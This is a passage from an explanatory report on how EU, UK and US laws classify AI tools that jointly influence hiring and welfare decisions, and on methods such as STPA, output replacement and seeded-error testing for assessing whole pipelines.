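The general definition of a provider may work better. As quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, it includes a public authority that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the authority pays a contractor to build a single page that combines the systems and calls it "CareBrief", the authority is the provider. If a software company sells the finished set under its own brand, the company is the provider. If officials open three systems in separate windows,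 nobody has developed a combined system, and it is unclear who would be responsible. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

The new provider will need information from the vendors. The amended Article 25(2), which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a vendor whose system someone else has made high-risk to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The summariser's vendor could therefore avoid having to disclose its error rates by adding such a clause to its terms.

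That sentence wouldn't necessarily protect the vendor's own classification. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or advertising promote them.

The authority could also rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. This rule exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, but it has no exception for disclaimers. The 2026 amendments made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. An authority would be wise to settle these terms before buying, since it will have less bargaining power once its officials depend on the tool.

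### Arguments for and against the combination rule

The European Commission's main reason for the rule is to prevent circumvention. Suppose a vendor sells a high-risk tool that recommends whether to grant a benefit. The vendor could split it into one module that extracts the claimant's income from her documents, another that looks up the income limit, and a third that prints the two numbers side by side. The official would see "Income: €1,450. Limit: €1,400." The page would contain no recommendation, but most officials could decide without one. If each module were classified separately, the vendor could avoid the high-risk label without changing what the official decides.

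The rule also makes classification depend less on how vendors package their products. As the Shapley calculations showed, a tool's share of the influence can change when another vendor merges two products into one. A class based on the whole configuration stays the same whether the authority buys one product or three. And if the combination has a provider, at least one organisation has to examine the results the tools produce together.

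One objection is that it is difficult to know where a configuration ends. The officials who decide home-care claims also use email, a spellchecker, a translation tool and a calendar, all of which may contain AI. The European Commission leaves out functions that are genuinely separable, put into service independently and irrelevant to the high-risk purpose. This excludes the calendar, but the translation tool is less clear. The draft exempts a tool that translates benefit applications because translation, though an unavoidable step, doesn't decide eligibility. But the same tool could be part of a high-risk system if the translation goes straight into a summariser.

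Caution would then burden both vendors and public authorities. A small vendor might have to meet requirements designed for recommenders, or stop selling to public authorities, although its tool only translates. Authorities might also keep their tools in separate windows to avoid becoming providers. Officials would have to copy text between them by hand, which would add work and mistakes without reducing the tools' influence.

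Vendors also complain that they can't see the final use. The transcriber's exemption could be correct on the day of sale and wrong a year later because a customer connected the unchanged product to other tools.

How serious this is depends on whether only the combined system becomes high-risk or its components do too. Paragraph 75 is mostly about the combined system, which suggests that the vendors' separate products keep their classification and the assembler takes on the new duties. But in paragraph 90, the European Commission writes that a system that meets an exemption condition "will still be classified as high-risk" if it is part of such a combination. On that reading, a customer could make a vendor's product high-risk without telling the vendor. The same transcription tool might also be high-risk in one office and exempt in another, which would undermine the aim of uniform classification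 across the EU.

The first reading is much more workable. It gives the duties to the organisation that knows how the tools fit together, while vendors would mainly have to supply information. It would also leave a translation tool or a transcriber alone until somebody built it into a system for deciding cases. It would limit circumvention, because a vendor that deliberately split its own recommender into modules would itself be the assembler. It would not cover the case of the three windows, where nobody has assembled anything but the tools may influence decisions just as much.

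A court might reject the combination rule. Article 6(3) refers to "an AI system" and contains nothing about combinations, so the rule rests on the European Commission's interpretation of what counts as one system. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the rules apply

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of privacy software, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the wording of paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 could still change.

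The European Union set these dates for the rules themselves in its July amendments:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start to apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and users of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

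Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standard on quality management came out in October 2026, but the others were still in development.

If a provider lawfully sells a high-risk tool before the rules start to apply, the Act covers that tool only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to the type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies of the same design. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no deadline. A company could buy a ranker in 2029 that is exempt from the high-risk rules because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027.

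Whether the high-risk rules apply to a combination again depends on what counts as a system. Suppose an employer connects a ranker, a summariser and a recommender in 2028, all unchanged since 2026. If the combination is a new system, its provider has to meet the high-risk rules from the start. If it is still three old systems, the employer could build a new pipeline to which none of those rules apply.

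## Other legal tests of how much a tool influenced a decision

The AI Act classifies a tool by the purpose its provider markets it for. Several other laws apply only when a tool has played a large enough part in an actual decision, so they can cover a ranker at one company but not the same ranker at another.

### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to determine which of two steps was the decision.

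SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

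The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The ruling closed a gap, because if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA would have decided nothing, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

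Under this reasoning, having a human at the end of a pipeline is a much weaker defence. If the score itself counts as the decision, the decision is clearly automated, because a computer produced it. The bank staff's later actions matter only as evidence of how much the score affects people.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog describes it as less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. So the same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank but not to another that studies every application, and SCHUFA can't tell from its own calculations which case applies.

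The phrase "in almost all cases" also needs a baseline, especially in hiring. Suppose the manager at the invented company has to reject 25 of the 30 finalists, and the five she hires are all among the ten the recommender named. She has rejected all 20 of the finalists it left out, but a random choice would have rejected about 83% of them on average, so her rejections are weaker evidence of reliance than they seem.

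### Several weak inputs

The SCHUFA judgment concerned one score from one company. Suppose instead that a bank buys scores from three agencies, each of which gives 20% of applicants a low score. The bank refuses 40% of applicants with one low score, 70% of those with two and 98% of those with three.

If the three agencies always agree, a low score from one comes with low scores from the other two, and the bank then refuses 98% of the time. By the CJEU's measure, the bank draws strongly on each score. The measure therefore works quite well for tools that duplicate one another, even though each tool's individual influence can be zero.

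If the agencies' scores are independent, a low score from a given agency leads to refusal about 52% of the time (0.64 × 40% + 0.32 × 70% + 0.04 × 98%). That is well short of "almost all cases", so none of the three scores would clearly count as a decision. Yet an applicant with three low scores is refused 98% of the time.

The purpose of the judgment favours treating the three scores together. The CJEU read "decision" broadly to stop companies from getting around Article 22 by calling a score merely preparatory. But its holding concerns a lender that draws strongly on "that" value, in the singular, and it would be odd to hold each agency responsible for a combination it may not know exists. An agency could explain its own score but couldn't reconsider the refusal.

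It seems more natural to look at the bank. If its software turns the three scores into a refusal, the bank has made an automated decision of its own. If a clerk does so by applying a fixed rule, the clerk arguably adds nothing. Either way, the bank is responsible for combining the scores, but it may still be unable to explain them, which is half of the gap the CJEU was trying to close.

In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the CJEU ruled that a person subject to such a score can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the competing interests. The ruling strengthens the position of someone like OQ but doesn't settle what happens when several weak scores combine.

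The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change, so Article 22 may well keep its present form.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

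The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. They generally allow solely automated decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

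The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. The invented company's decisions clearly wouldn't count as entirely automated under this test, because its staff may reopen any application, but under the general test an opportunity that nobody uses isn't enough to avoid that label.

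In 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools. Most thought they were not making automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were (ICO, *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?*).

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who receives each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. She is trained to review everyone, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she submits them herself. One hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions.

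Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. The reviewer must understand the system, take account of the data behind the decision and have the authority to change the outcome. In *AI and Recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

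At the invented company, the ranker's 500 rejections and the answer scorer's 70 would almost certainly be solely automated if nobody opened the files. Whether the filter's 400 rejections are too depends on how the filter works. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human isn't making its own decision. This would apply to a filter that checks whether applicants hold a required licence, but not to one that assesses whether their experience is relevant.

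The company could avoid automated decisions by having someone read all 970 of those applications. At three minutes each, that would take 48.5 hours, so the legal safeguards would probably be cheaper.

The summariser is harder to classify. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an AI tool that summarises a meeting, which in most cases is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone. A profile that a manager uses to choose whom to hire could have a significant effect. Even if the summariser doesn't make a decision, it affects whether the manager's involvement is meaningful, because she may never see the facts it left out.

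The UK test can take account of several tools together because it depends on what the human contributed to a decision. If five tools leave the manager with nothing to contribute, it doesn't matter that none of them dominates. But the result depends on what counts as the decision. If the company says the decision is the choice of 5 people from 30, the manager was plainly involved. If each rejection is a decision, she had no part in 970 of them. The ICO's treatment of the red candidates supports the second view.

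### California's narrower rule

California's privacy regulator proposed a broad test in 2023 and then narrowed it twice. The original proposal covered any system that facilitated human decision-making "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. The first revision covered tools that replaced human decision-making or substantially facilitated it, which meant being a "key factor" in the human's decision.

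California's final rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a tool does this when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

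The difference matters most for the recommender. Under the "key factor" version, it would probably have been covered if the manager gave its list a lot of weight. Under the final rules, it isn't covered if the manager understands the list, reads the profiles and can hire someone else, even if she follows the list every time. The agency made the change to focus on riskier uses, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere. It says it may revisit the definition.

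The filter, ranker and answer scorer would still be covered if nobody reviewed the people they rejected. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then notify people before using the tool, explain its logic to those who ask and, in some cases, let people opt out.

The rules also don't clearly deal with a reviewer whose "other relevant information" comes from another AI tool. The manager compares the recommender's list with the profiles, which the summariser wrote. A strict regulator could decide that she hasn't reviewed the relevant information. A lenient one could accept the profiles as an independent check, and adding a second AI tool would then help the employer get the first one exempted.

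### New York City's test of weight

New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, has the most precise test of influence. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies solely on its score, classification or recommendation, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors. The employer must then have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year and must notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

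The test is precise enough to show how a combination of tools can escape it. Suppose an employer gives three AI scores 30% of the weight each and an interview with the manager 10%. No score outweighs every other criterion, so none of the three tools is covered on that ground, although together they have 90% of the weight. If the employer first averaged them into a single AI score, that score would have 90% of the weight and would be covered, even though the candidates' results would be the same.

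The invented company's filter, ranker and answer scorer would probably be covered, because each determines by itself who advances. The recommender would be covered only if the manager gave its list more weight than anything else. The summariser would normally not be covered, because it writes a profile rather than a score or recommendation.

The audits compare each tool's selection rates by sex and ethnicity, so each tool's result could look acceptable even when the whole process is much less equal, as in the earlier example with four selection stages. The law requires employers to publish a summary of the results but doesn't set a minimum ratio between these rates.

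### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

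Colorado's old AI law regulated "high-risk" systems and included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the new law drops, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) says the new law applies to tools that process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions and recommendations, in areas including employment, lending, health care and essential government services.

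In Colorado, "materially influence" concerns a tool's part in decisions about consumers. The National Law Review explains it as playing a "meaningful role" in such a decision. The AI Act's exemption test has similar wording, but a provider applies it before selling a tool.

If courts read it that way, Colorado's threshold is the lowest of the five. A recommender can play a meaningful role even if the manager studies every profile and sometimes disagrees. A low threshold also excludes fewer combinations of tools, because each of New York's three 30% scores would surely meet it. Ten tools that each have a very small effect could still fall below it, and it is unclear whether anyone would then consider them together.

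### The tests applied to the hiring pipeline

The table assumes that nobody reviews the applicants the first three tools reject and that the filter does more than apply a simple rule.

| Test | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 | Tools probably covered | Counts tools together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | The user draws strongly on an automated output | In force | Filter, ranker, answer scorer; perhaps recommender | Unsettled |
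| UK | No meaningful human involvement in the decision | In force | Filter, ranker, answer scorer | In effect, by looking at what the human contributed |
| California | The business uses the output without human involvement | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Filter, ranker, answer scorer | No clear rule |
| New York City | The output is the only or weightiest criterion, or overrules others | In force | Filter, ranker, answer scorer; perhaps recommender | No, unless the employer merges the outputs |
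| Colorado | The tool materially influences the decision | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Filter, ranker, answer scorer, recommender | Unclear |

All five tests would probably cover the tools that remove 970 of the 1,000 applicants, and nobody would need to calculate a joint influence to apply them. The tests differ mainly on the recommender. The summariser is the most likely to fall outside all five because it doesn't score or reject anyone, although the manager's choice among the finalists depends heavily on its summaries.

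None of the tests adds the tools' influences together. The UK test comes closest to covering their combined influence because it starts from the decision and the human's part in it, whereas New York's starts from each output.

### Intended purpose and actual use

A test of intended purpose, like the AI Act's, lets a vendor know its duties before the first sale. A regulator can check the classification from the instructions and advertising, and an applicant doesn't have to prove that the tool affected her. But customers may use the tool differently than the vendor intended. In its work on recruitment, the ICO found that many providers hadn't designed or marketed their tools to make decisions, but employers were using them that way.

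Tests based on how a tool is actually used cover this. They can also cover the benefits official who uses three AI tools in separate windows, a case the AI Act's combination rule may miss. The UK test would be met if the official contributed nothing meaningful to the decision.

But a test of actual use can usually be applied only after the tool is in place, and perhaps after it has harmed someone. The result can change if a recruiter gets busier and stops opening the lower-ranked files. A vendor can't know this in advance, and even the employer may not notice. The two kinds of test therefore work better together, with vendors responsible for foreseeable uses and employers for what their staff do.

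### What an affected person would need to prove

Suppose the answer scorer gives a candidate a low mark and she never hears from the manager. To show that the tool decided her case, she would need to know that the company used it, what mark it gave her and what the recruiter looked at before rejecting her. If her recorded answers last 12 minutes and the company's log shows that the recruiter had her page open for 9 seconds, she has strong evidence that nobody reviewed them, which could be enough under the UK or California test.

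If the recruiter listened to all 12 minutes and then rejected her, the log would not show whether the low mark influenced him. Finding out would require comparing his decisions with those of recruiters who hadn't seen the marks. SCHUFA, New York's rule on weight and Colorado's law may require proof of how strongly a tool influenced a person who did review the case, which is harder to establish than the absence of any human review.

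It would also help the candidate to know what happened to others. If 69 of the 70 people with low marks were rejected without anyone opening their files, her case looks like part of a pattern. In the EU and the UK she can ask the company for the personal data it holds about her, which should normally include her mark, her profile and any recommendation, but she can't use that right to get other candidates' results. OQ benefited from a court's finding about how banks generally treat low scores, which she could hardly have established from her own file.

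Under the GDPR, a person's right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision depends on the decision being automated, but she may need that explanation to show that the decision was automated. The ICO's draft guidance would help by having organisations record how a human was involved in each decision. Regulators can also ask for more information than an individual can. The ICO saw employers' internal assessments and technical demonstrations, though the employers took part voluntarily.

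Proving the combined effect of several tools is harder still. An applicant whom the filter rejected needs to examine only that tool, but a finalist who lost out after a low mark, a lukewarm profile and a negative recommendation would need all three outputs, her original file and some way of knowing whether the later outputs relied on the first. Even then, she couldn't rerun the process without the mark to see whether the manager would have hired her.

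## Methods for assessing a whole pipeline

A full assessment takes five steps. The assessor decides which harms matter, maps the components and the data that passes between them, marks where cases or information drop out, measures influence, and then assigns duties. An assessor who starts with the tools instead of the harms will probably end up with a separate report on each tool. In a hiring pipeline, the company can measure the answer scorer's influence by rerunning the process without its mark, but a rejected applicant can't.

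### Starting from the harm

Safety engineers developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a top-down method, for industries such as aviation and energy. It treats accidents as failures of control, not just failures of individual parts, so it can identify a dangerous process even when every part works as intended.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. She then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback they receive. Next she looks for *unsafe control actions*, such as skipping a needed check or doing it too late. Finally, she writes scenarios in which these actions lead to a loss.

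An analyst can find a gap in the invented company's controls without running any tools. One loss to prevent is the rejection of a strong applicant whose file nobody has read. As a control, recruiters can reopen any application that the filter rejected, but they have little reason to do so because nothing shows them which of the 400 rejections were close.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies written benefit rules and doesn't learn from data. Eight people from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups took part. Six of them drew maps of the system, which the researchers merged.

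In one scenario, Avola works from out-of-date records and wrongly recommends refusing a claim. The caseworker trusts Avola because it simply "implements the law", and the claimant loses her benefit. If she complains, her complaint goes to the caseworker handling her case. The municipality didn't track error rates, so ten similar complaints might never reveal a common cause. Its own rights assessment included a question about which error measures it used. The answer was that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify.

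A test of Avola alone would not have covered the complaints procedure. But the scenarios are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations and did not interview Avola's developers, and STPA doesn't estimate how often failures occur. Their study may still be the closest thing to a published assessment of a whole advisory pipeline. No published study seems to have combined a map like theirs with measurements of joint influence in a real pipeline, though companies and agencies may have done this privately.

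STPA can also explain past failures. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe used it in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* to analyse the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The tax authority had a "1x1" box for marking cases that needed further assessment. The box served that purpose there, but staff at the national debt collection centre believed it marked verified fraud, and people lost the right to a personal payment plan as a result. Because Enbergs and colleagues already knew the outcome, their analysis can't show that STPA would have caught the misunderstanding in time.

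Most of STPA seems to carry over to newer AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that the method needed only a few adaptations when tried on three kinds of system, including generative models.

### Mapping what drops out

The map should show what information each component uses and what it does not pass on. For the hiring pipeline, it might look like this.

| Component | Works from | Cases removed | Information that later steps lose |
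|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility filter | Applications | 400 | How close each rejected applicant came |
| Ranker | Applications | 500 | How small the gaps between neighbours were |
| Answer scorer | Interview answers | 70 | How uncertain each mark was |
| Summariser | Full files | None | Anything left out of the profile |
| Recommender | Profiles | None, though it leaves 20 people off its list | Which candidates were close calls |

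The assessor should also mark every input or language model that two components share, because a single fault there can cause errors in both. In this pipeline, the recommender and the manager both depend on the profiles. A recruiter who pastes applications into a chatbot has also added a component, although it won't appear in any contract.

People outside the organisation can help map the pipeline. In the Avola study, civil society staff added several complaint routes that the municipality's public register of algorithms left out. They also wondered whether caseworkers were under pressure to agree with Avola, because caseworkers might have to justify each disagreement in writing to quality-control staff.

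### Replacing outputs

To measure influence on past cases, the tester replaces each component's output alone, then all the outputs together, then the outputs of any group that shares a source according to the map. With five components, that might take eight or nine versions instead of 32.

An assessor needs to test versions of the pipeline with each component replaced separately, even if replacing them all at once changes little, because two faults can cancel out. Suppose the answer scorer gives everyone 5 points too many and the company has set the pass mark 5 points too high. Correcting only one of these faults would change who passes, although correcting both would not. The current results are fine, but they could go wrong as soon as the scorer's vendor corrects it and the company leaves the pass mark unchanged.

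The order of candidates can also confuse the results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models on pairs of résumés, and all four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, two of them chose the weaker one more than half the time. Replacing a ranker's list changes both which candidates a later model reads and the order in which it reads them, so the tester should shuffle the order and repeat the run several times.

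Testers can give different versions of a claim to different officials so that nobody decides the same claim twice, but officials won't always agree even on identical material. Suppose two officials with the same material disagree on 10% of claims, and the rate rises to 22% when one works from careful human replacements for the tools' outputs. With 200 claims in each comparison, the tester can be fairly confident that the tools made a difference, but with 50 the gap could easily be chance.

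A replacement test counts how many outcomes change, not how many mistakes the tools make. If the tools are better than the reference that replaces them, most of the changes will make outcomes worse.

### Planting errors

A seeded-error test puts a known mistake into an early output and follows it through the later steps. The tester might take 100 old profiles and change "careful, if sometimes slow" to "struggles with deadlines", or delete the reason for a career gap. She then checks which errors affect the recommendation, which the manager notices, and which change the decision.

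Suppose 70 of the 100 seeded errors affect the recommendation, the manager spots 15, and 25 change the decision. If an audit finds that 5% of real profiles contain errors like these, they probably change about 1.25% of decisions (0.05 × 0.25). This estimate needs both the audit, which measures how often the summariser makes such errors, and the seeded test, which measures how often they change a decision.

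Researchers have built some of the material for such tests. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes a way to generate pairs of résumés for which the right choice is known. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses language models to write synthetic résumés that keep qualifications separate from demographic signals, and checks how a ranking system treats them. This tests only one component, but the company could send the same résumés through all five.

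The planted errors should include omissions and misread rules, not just typing mistakes like those Beck's participants mostly caught. The tester should use copies of old cases, or correct each error before the decision takes effect. Staff who know about the test will probably be more alert than usual, so the results may somewhat overstate how many errors they normally catch.

### Comparing with people who have no AI

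Replacing outputs can't show whether the company would choose better people without the tools. To find that out, the company needs a comparison group and a fair judge of the results.

The first experiment by Aka and colleagues is a good model. They advertised four jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant either to a recruiter who saw the AI's report on the interview or to one who didn't. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5.

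Both groups of recruiters also saw a machine-made résumé score, so the experiment measured what the report added to an already partly automated process. Assessing the whole pipeline would need a comparison group of recruiters who see no filter results, ranks, marks, profiles or recommendations. To keep their workload realistic, the company might give them a random sample of 100 applications, or let them use the method it used before buying the tools.

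This kind of test can favour the AI, as it did here. It can't show which of several tools caused a difference, or how the people both groups rejected would have done.

### Auditing the original files

A company can extend the blind audit of a ranker's rejected applicants to the whole pipeline. An independent reviewer takes a sample of finished cases, including applicants who exited at each step, and decides them again from the original files. When she disagrees with the result, she traces the case back to the step where it went wrong.

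The company should also log how often staff open the originals. On the platform that Aka and colleagues studied, each AI report had a link to the interview video and transcript, but recruiters mostly didn't use it.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses | Who needs access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing outputs | How many outcomes depend on the tools | Whether those outcomes are right | The operator, with stored inputs and outputs for every step |
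| Planting errors | How far a known mistake travels | How common real mistakes are, and kinds nobody thought to plant | The operator, with permission to alter outputs between steps |
| Comparing with no AI | Whether the tools improve results | Which tool is responsible | The operator, with enough staff to assign cases at random |
| Auditing original files | Wrong outcomes in finished cases | Errors already in the file, such as a bad translation | An independent reviewer, with the files of rejected people too |

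### Taking the highest rating or adding the parts

If an organisation has already rated each tool in a pipeline, the simplest way to rate the whole pipeline is to take the highest of those ratings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores each AI agent as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, such as how easily someone can undo its actions. One high score puts the agent in the high tier, and a system of several agents takes the highest tier among them.

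This prevents other agents' lower ratings from offsetting a dangerous agent's high rating in an average. But a set of low-rated agents always gets a low rating, whatever they do together. The framework gives the lowest score for authority to act to agents whose output is "read-only or advisory", which describes every tool in this kind of pipeline. It gives a medium score to agents in chained workflows, so an assessor who knows about the chain would move them up a tier, but the pipeline still can't get a high rating unless one of its agents has one.

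Hiring tools might be in the high tier anyway, because they handle regulated personal data. The rating would be appropriate, but it would be the same even if nobody acted on the tools' outputs.

A different problem with adding component risks is that interactions can be measured only by testing the components together. Banerjee and Raju allow for extra terms in their CENTRY model to represent interactions, and for extra components such as human oversight and outside tools. In the home-care example, the three tools' separate influences add up to 8%, but their joint influence is 12%, so the interaction term for influence is 4 percentage points. The authority can learn this only by replacing the outputs together, which already gives it the total. The terms may help it find the cause, but it still has to run the joint test. The number of possible terms also grows quickly, from four with three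 tools to 26 with five.

### Influence against consequence

A method from medical regulation suits a pipeline better because it starts from the question the AI helps to answer. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, combines two ratings. *Model influence* is the weight of the AI's evidence relative to other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be, regardless of how the organisation uses the model. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists the guidance as not yet final.

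The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In a trial of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In a factory, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the risk medium.

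To apply this to a pipeline, the assessor treats all the tools' outputs as one body of AI evidence and asks what other evidence the decider has. The recommender has moderate influence when rated alone, because the manager can also read the profiles. The summariser might get the same rating, because she also has the recommendations. When the two are rated together, she has almost no other evidence unless she opens the files. Evidence should count as independent only if no component produced, selected or shortened it. The factory's sample passes this test because someone measures the vials directly. Interviews that the manager conducts herself would give her independent evidence about the 30 finalists, but not about the other 970.

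*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) extends the idea beyond medicine. It rates AI recommendations on bank loans as high risk, predictions of which students will struggle as medium-high, and automated appointment scheduling as low to medium. For the loan tool, it proposes that a loan officer make the final decision, so that the officer can consider exceptional circumstances and override the tool.

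That remedy may not reduce the tool's influence much, because people often follow recommendations. The bank should measure influence again once the officer is in place and lower the rating only if she has reduced it. Neither the FDA nor Kandikatla and Radeljić set a number at which influence becomes high, so the bank would have to choose its own threshold, ideally before seeing the result.

### When a check can lower a rating

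ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), since replaced by a 2018 edition, lets car makers split a safety requirement between two parts only if the parts are sufficiently independent and each can meet the original requirement by itself. The standard grades requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers may meet a D requirement with two parts built to level B, or with one at C and one at A. If the parts aren't independent enough, both keep level D. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) describes the same rule for self-driving cars.

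Suppose an airbag must never go off by mistake, and it fires only if two separate circuits agree. Either circuit can prevent a mistaken firing, so the engineers may be able to build each to a lower safety level than a single circuit would need. Two copies of the same software generally wouldn't justify the lower level, because they could fail in the same way.

The home-care summariser could face a similar test, with the requirement that no important fact about the claimant gets lost. If the official always reads the transcript properly, she can meet that requirement without the summariser, so a lower rating for the summariser is defensible. If she reads only the summary, she can't notice what it omits, so the summariser should keep the full rating of the decision. A rule like the car makers' would require somebody to show that she checks the transcript, whereas the EU's exemptions let a vendor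 assume that she will.

Filters in a row don't qualify when the requirement is to avoid rejecting good applicants, because neither tool can meet that requirement alone. The ranker can't restore an applicant the eligibility filter has removed. The company would need parallel routes, such as a recruiter who separately searches all 1,000 applications and can put people forward herself.

When engineers reduce a part's level, ISO also requires them to mark the part with its original level, as in "B(D)". Public registers could do the same. A buyer who saw the entry "low (part of a high-risk benefits decision)" would know that the low rating depends on something else in the process.

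Other parts of the standard don't transfer well. It covers malfunctions, but a ranker can work as designed and still be unfair. Independence is also harder to establish for people than for circuits, because a reviewer who has seen a recommendation may read the file differently. The rule also generally doesn't apply to the part that chooses between two channels. In a hiring pipeline that part is the manager, so having two good tools doesn't justify scrutinizing her decisions less.

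### Assigning duties

The operator should be responsible for testing the whole pipeline, because it is usually the only organisation that can run every step. Vendors should have to supply error rates, record what their tools pass on, and give notice before they change anything. Other duties should depend on the test results. If planted omissions regularly reach the decision, for instance, the summariser's vendor should measure omissions, and the employer should give the manager time to read the files.

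Someone also needs the authority to stop the pipeline. Complaints should go to a person who can compare them across cases, as well as to the caseworker who made the decision.

### Practical objections

These tests take a lot of staff time. Suppose the home-care authority tests 200 old claims. Preparing careful transcripts, summaries and searches by hand takes three hours per claim, or 600 hours in total. Officials then decide five versions of each claim at half an hour per version, which adds 500 hours. If an authority handles 20,000 claims a year, the total of 1,100 hours comes to about three minutes per claim. If it handles only 500, the total comes to more than two hours per claim, which is hard to justify.

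A small organisation could start by drawing the map, which takes little work and shows which removals nobody reviews. It could then audit a few dozen original files and stop there unless it finds a serious problem. Several small authorities with the same set-up could share one full test.

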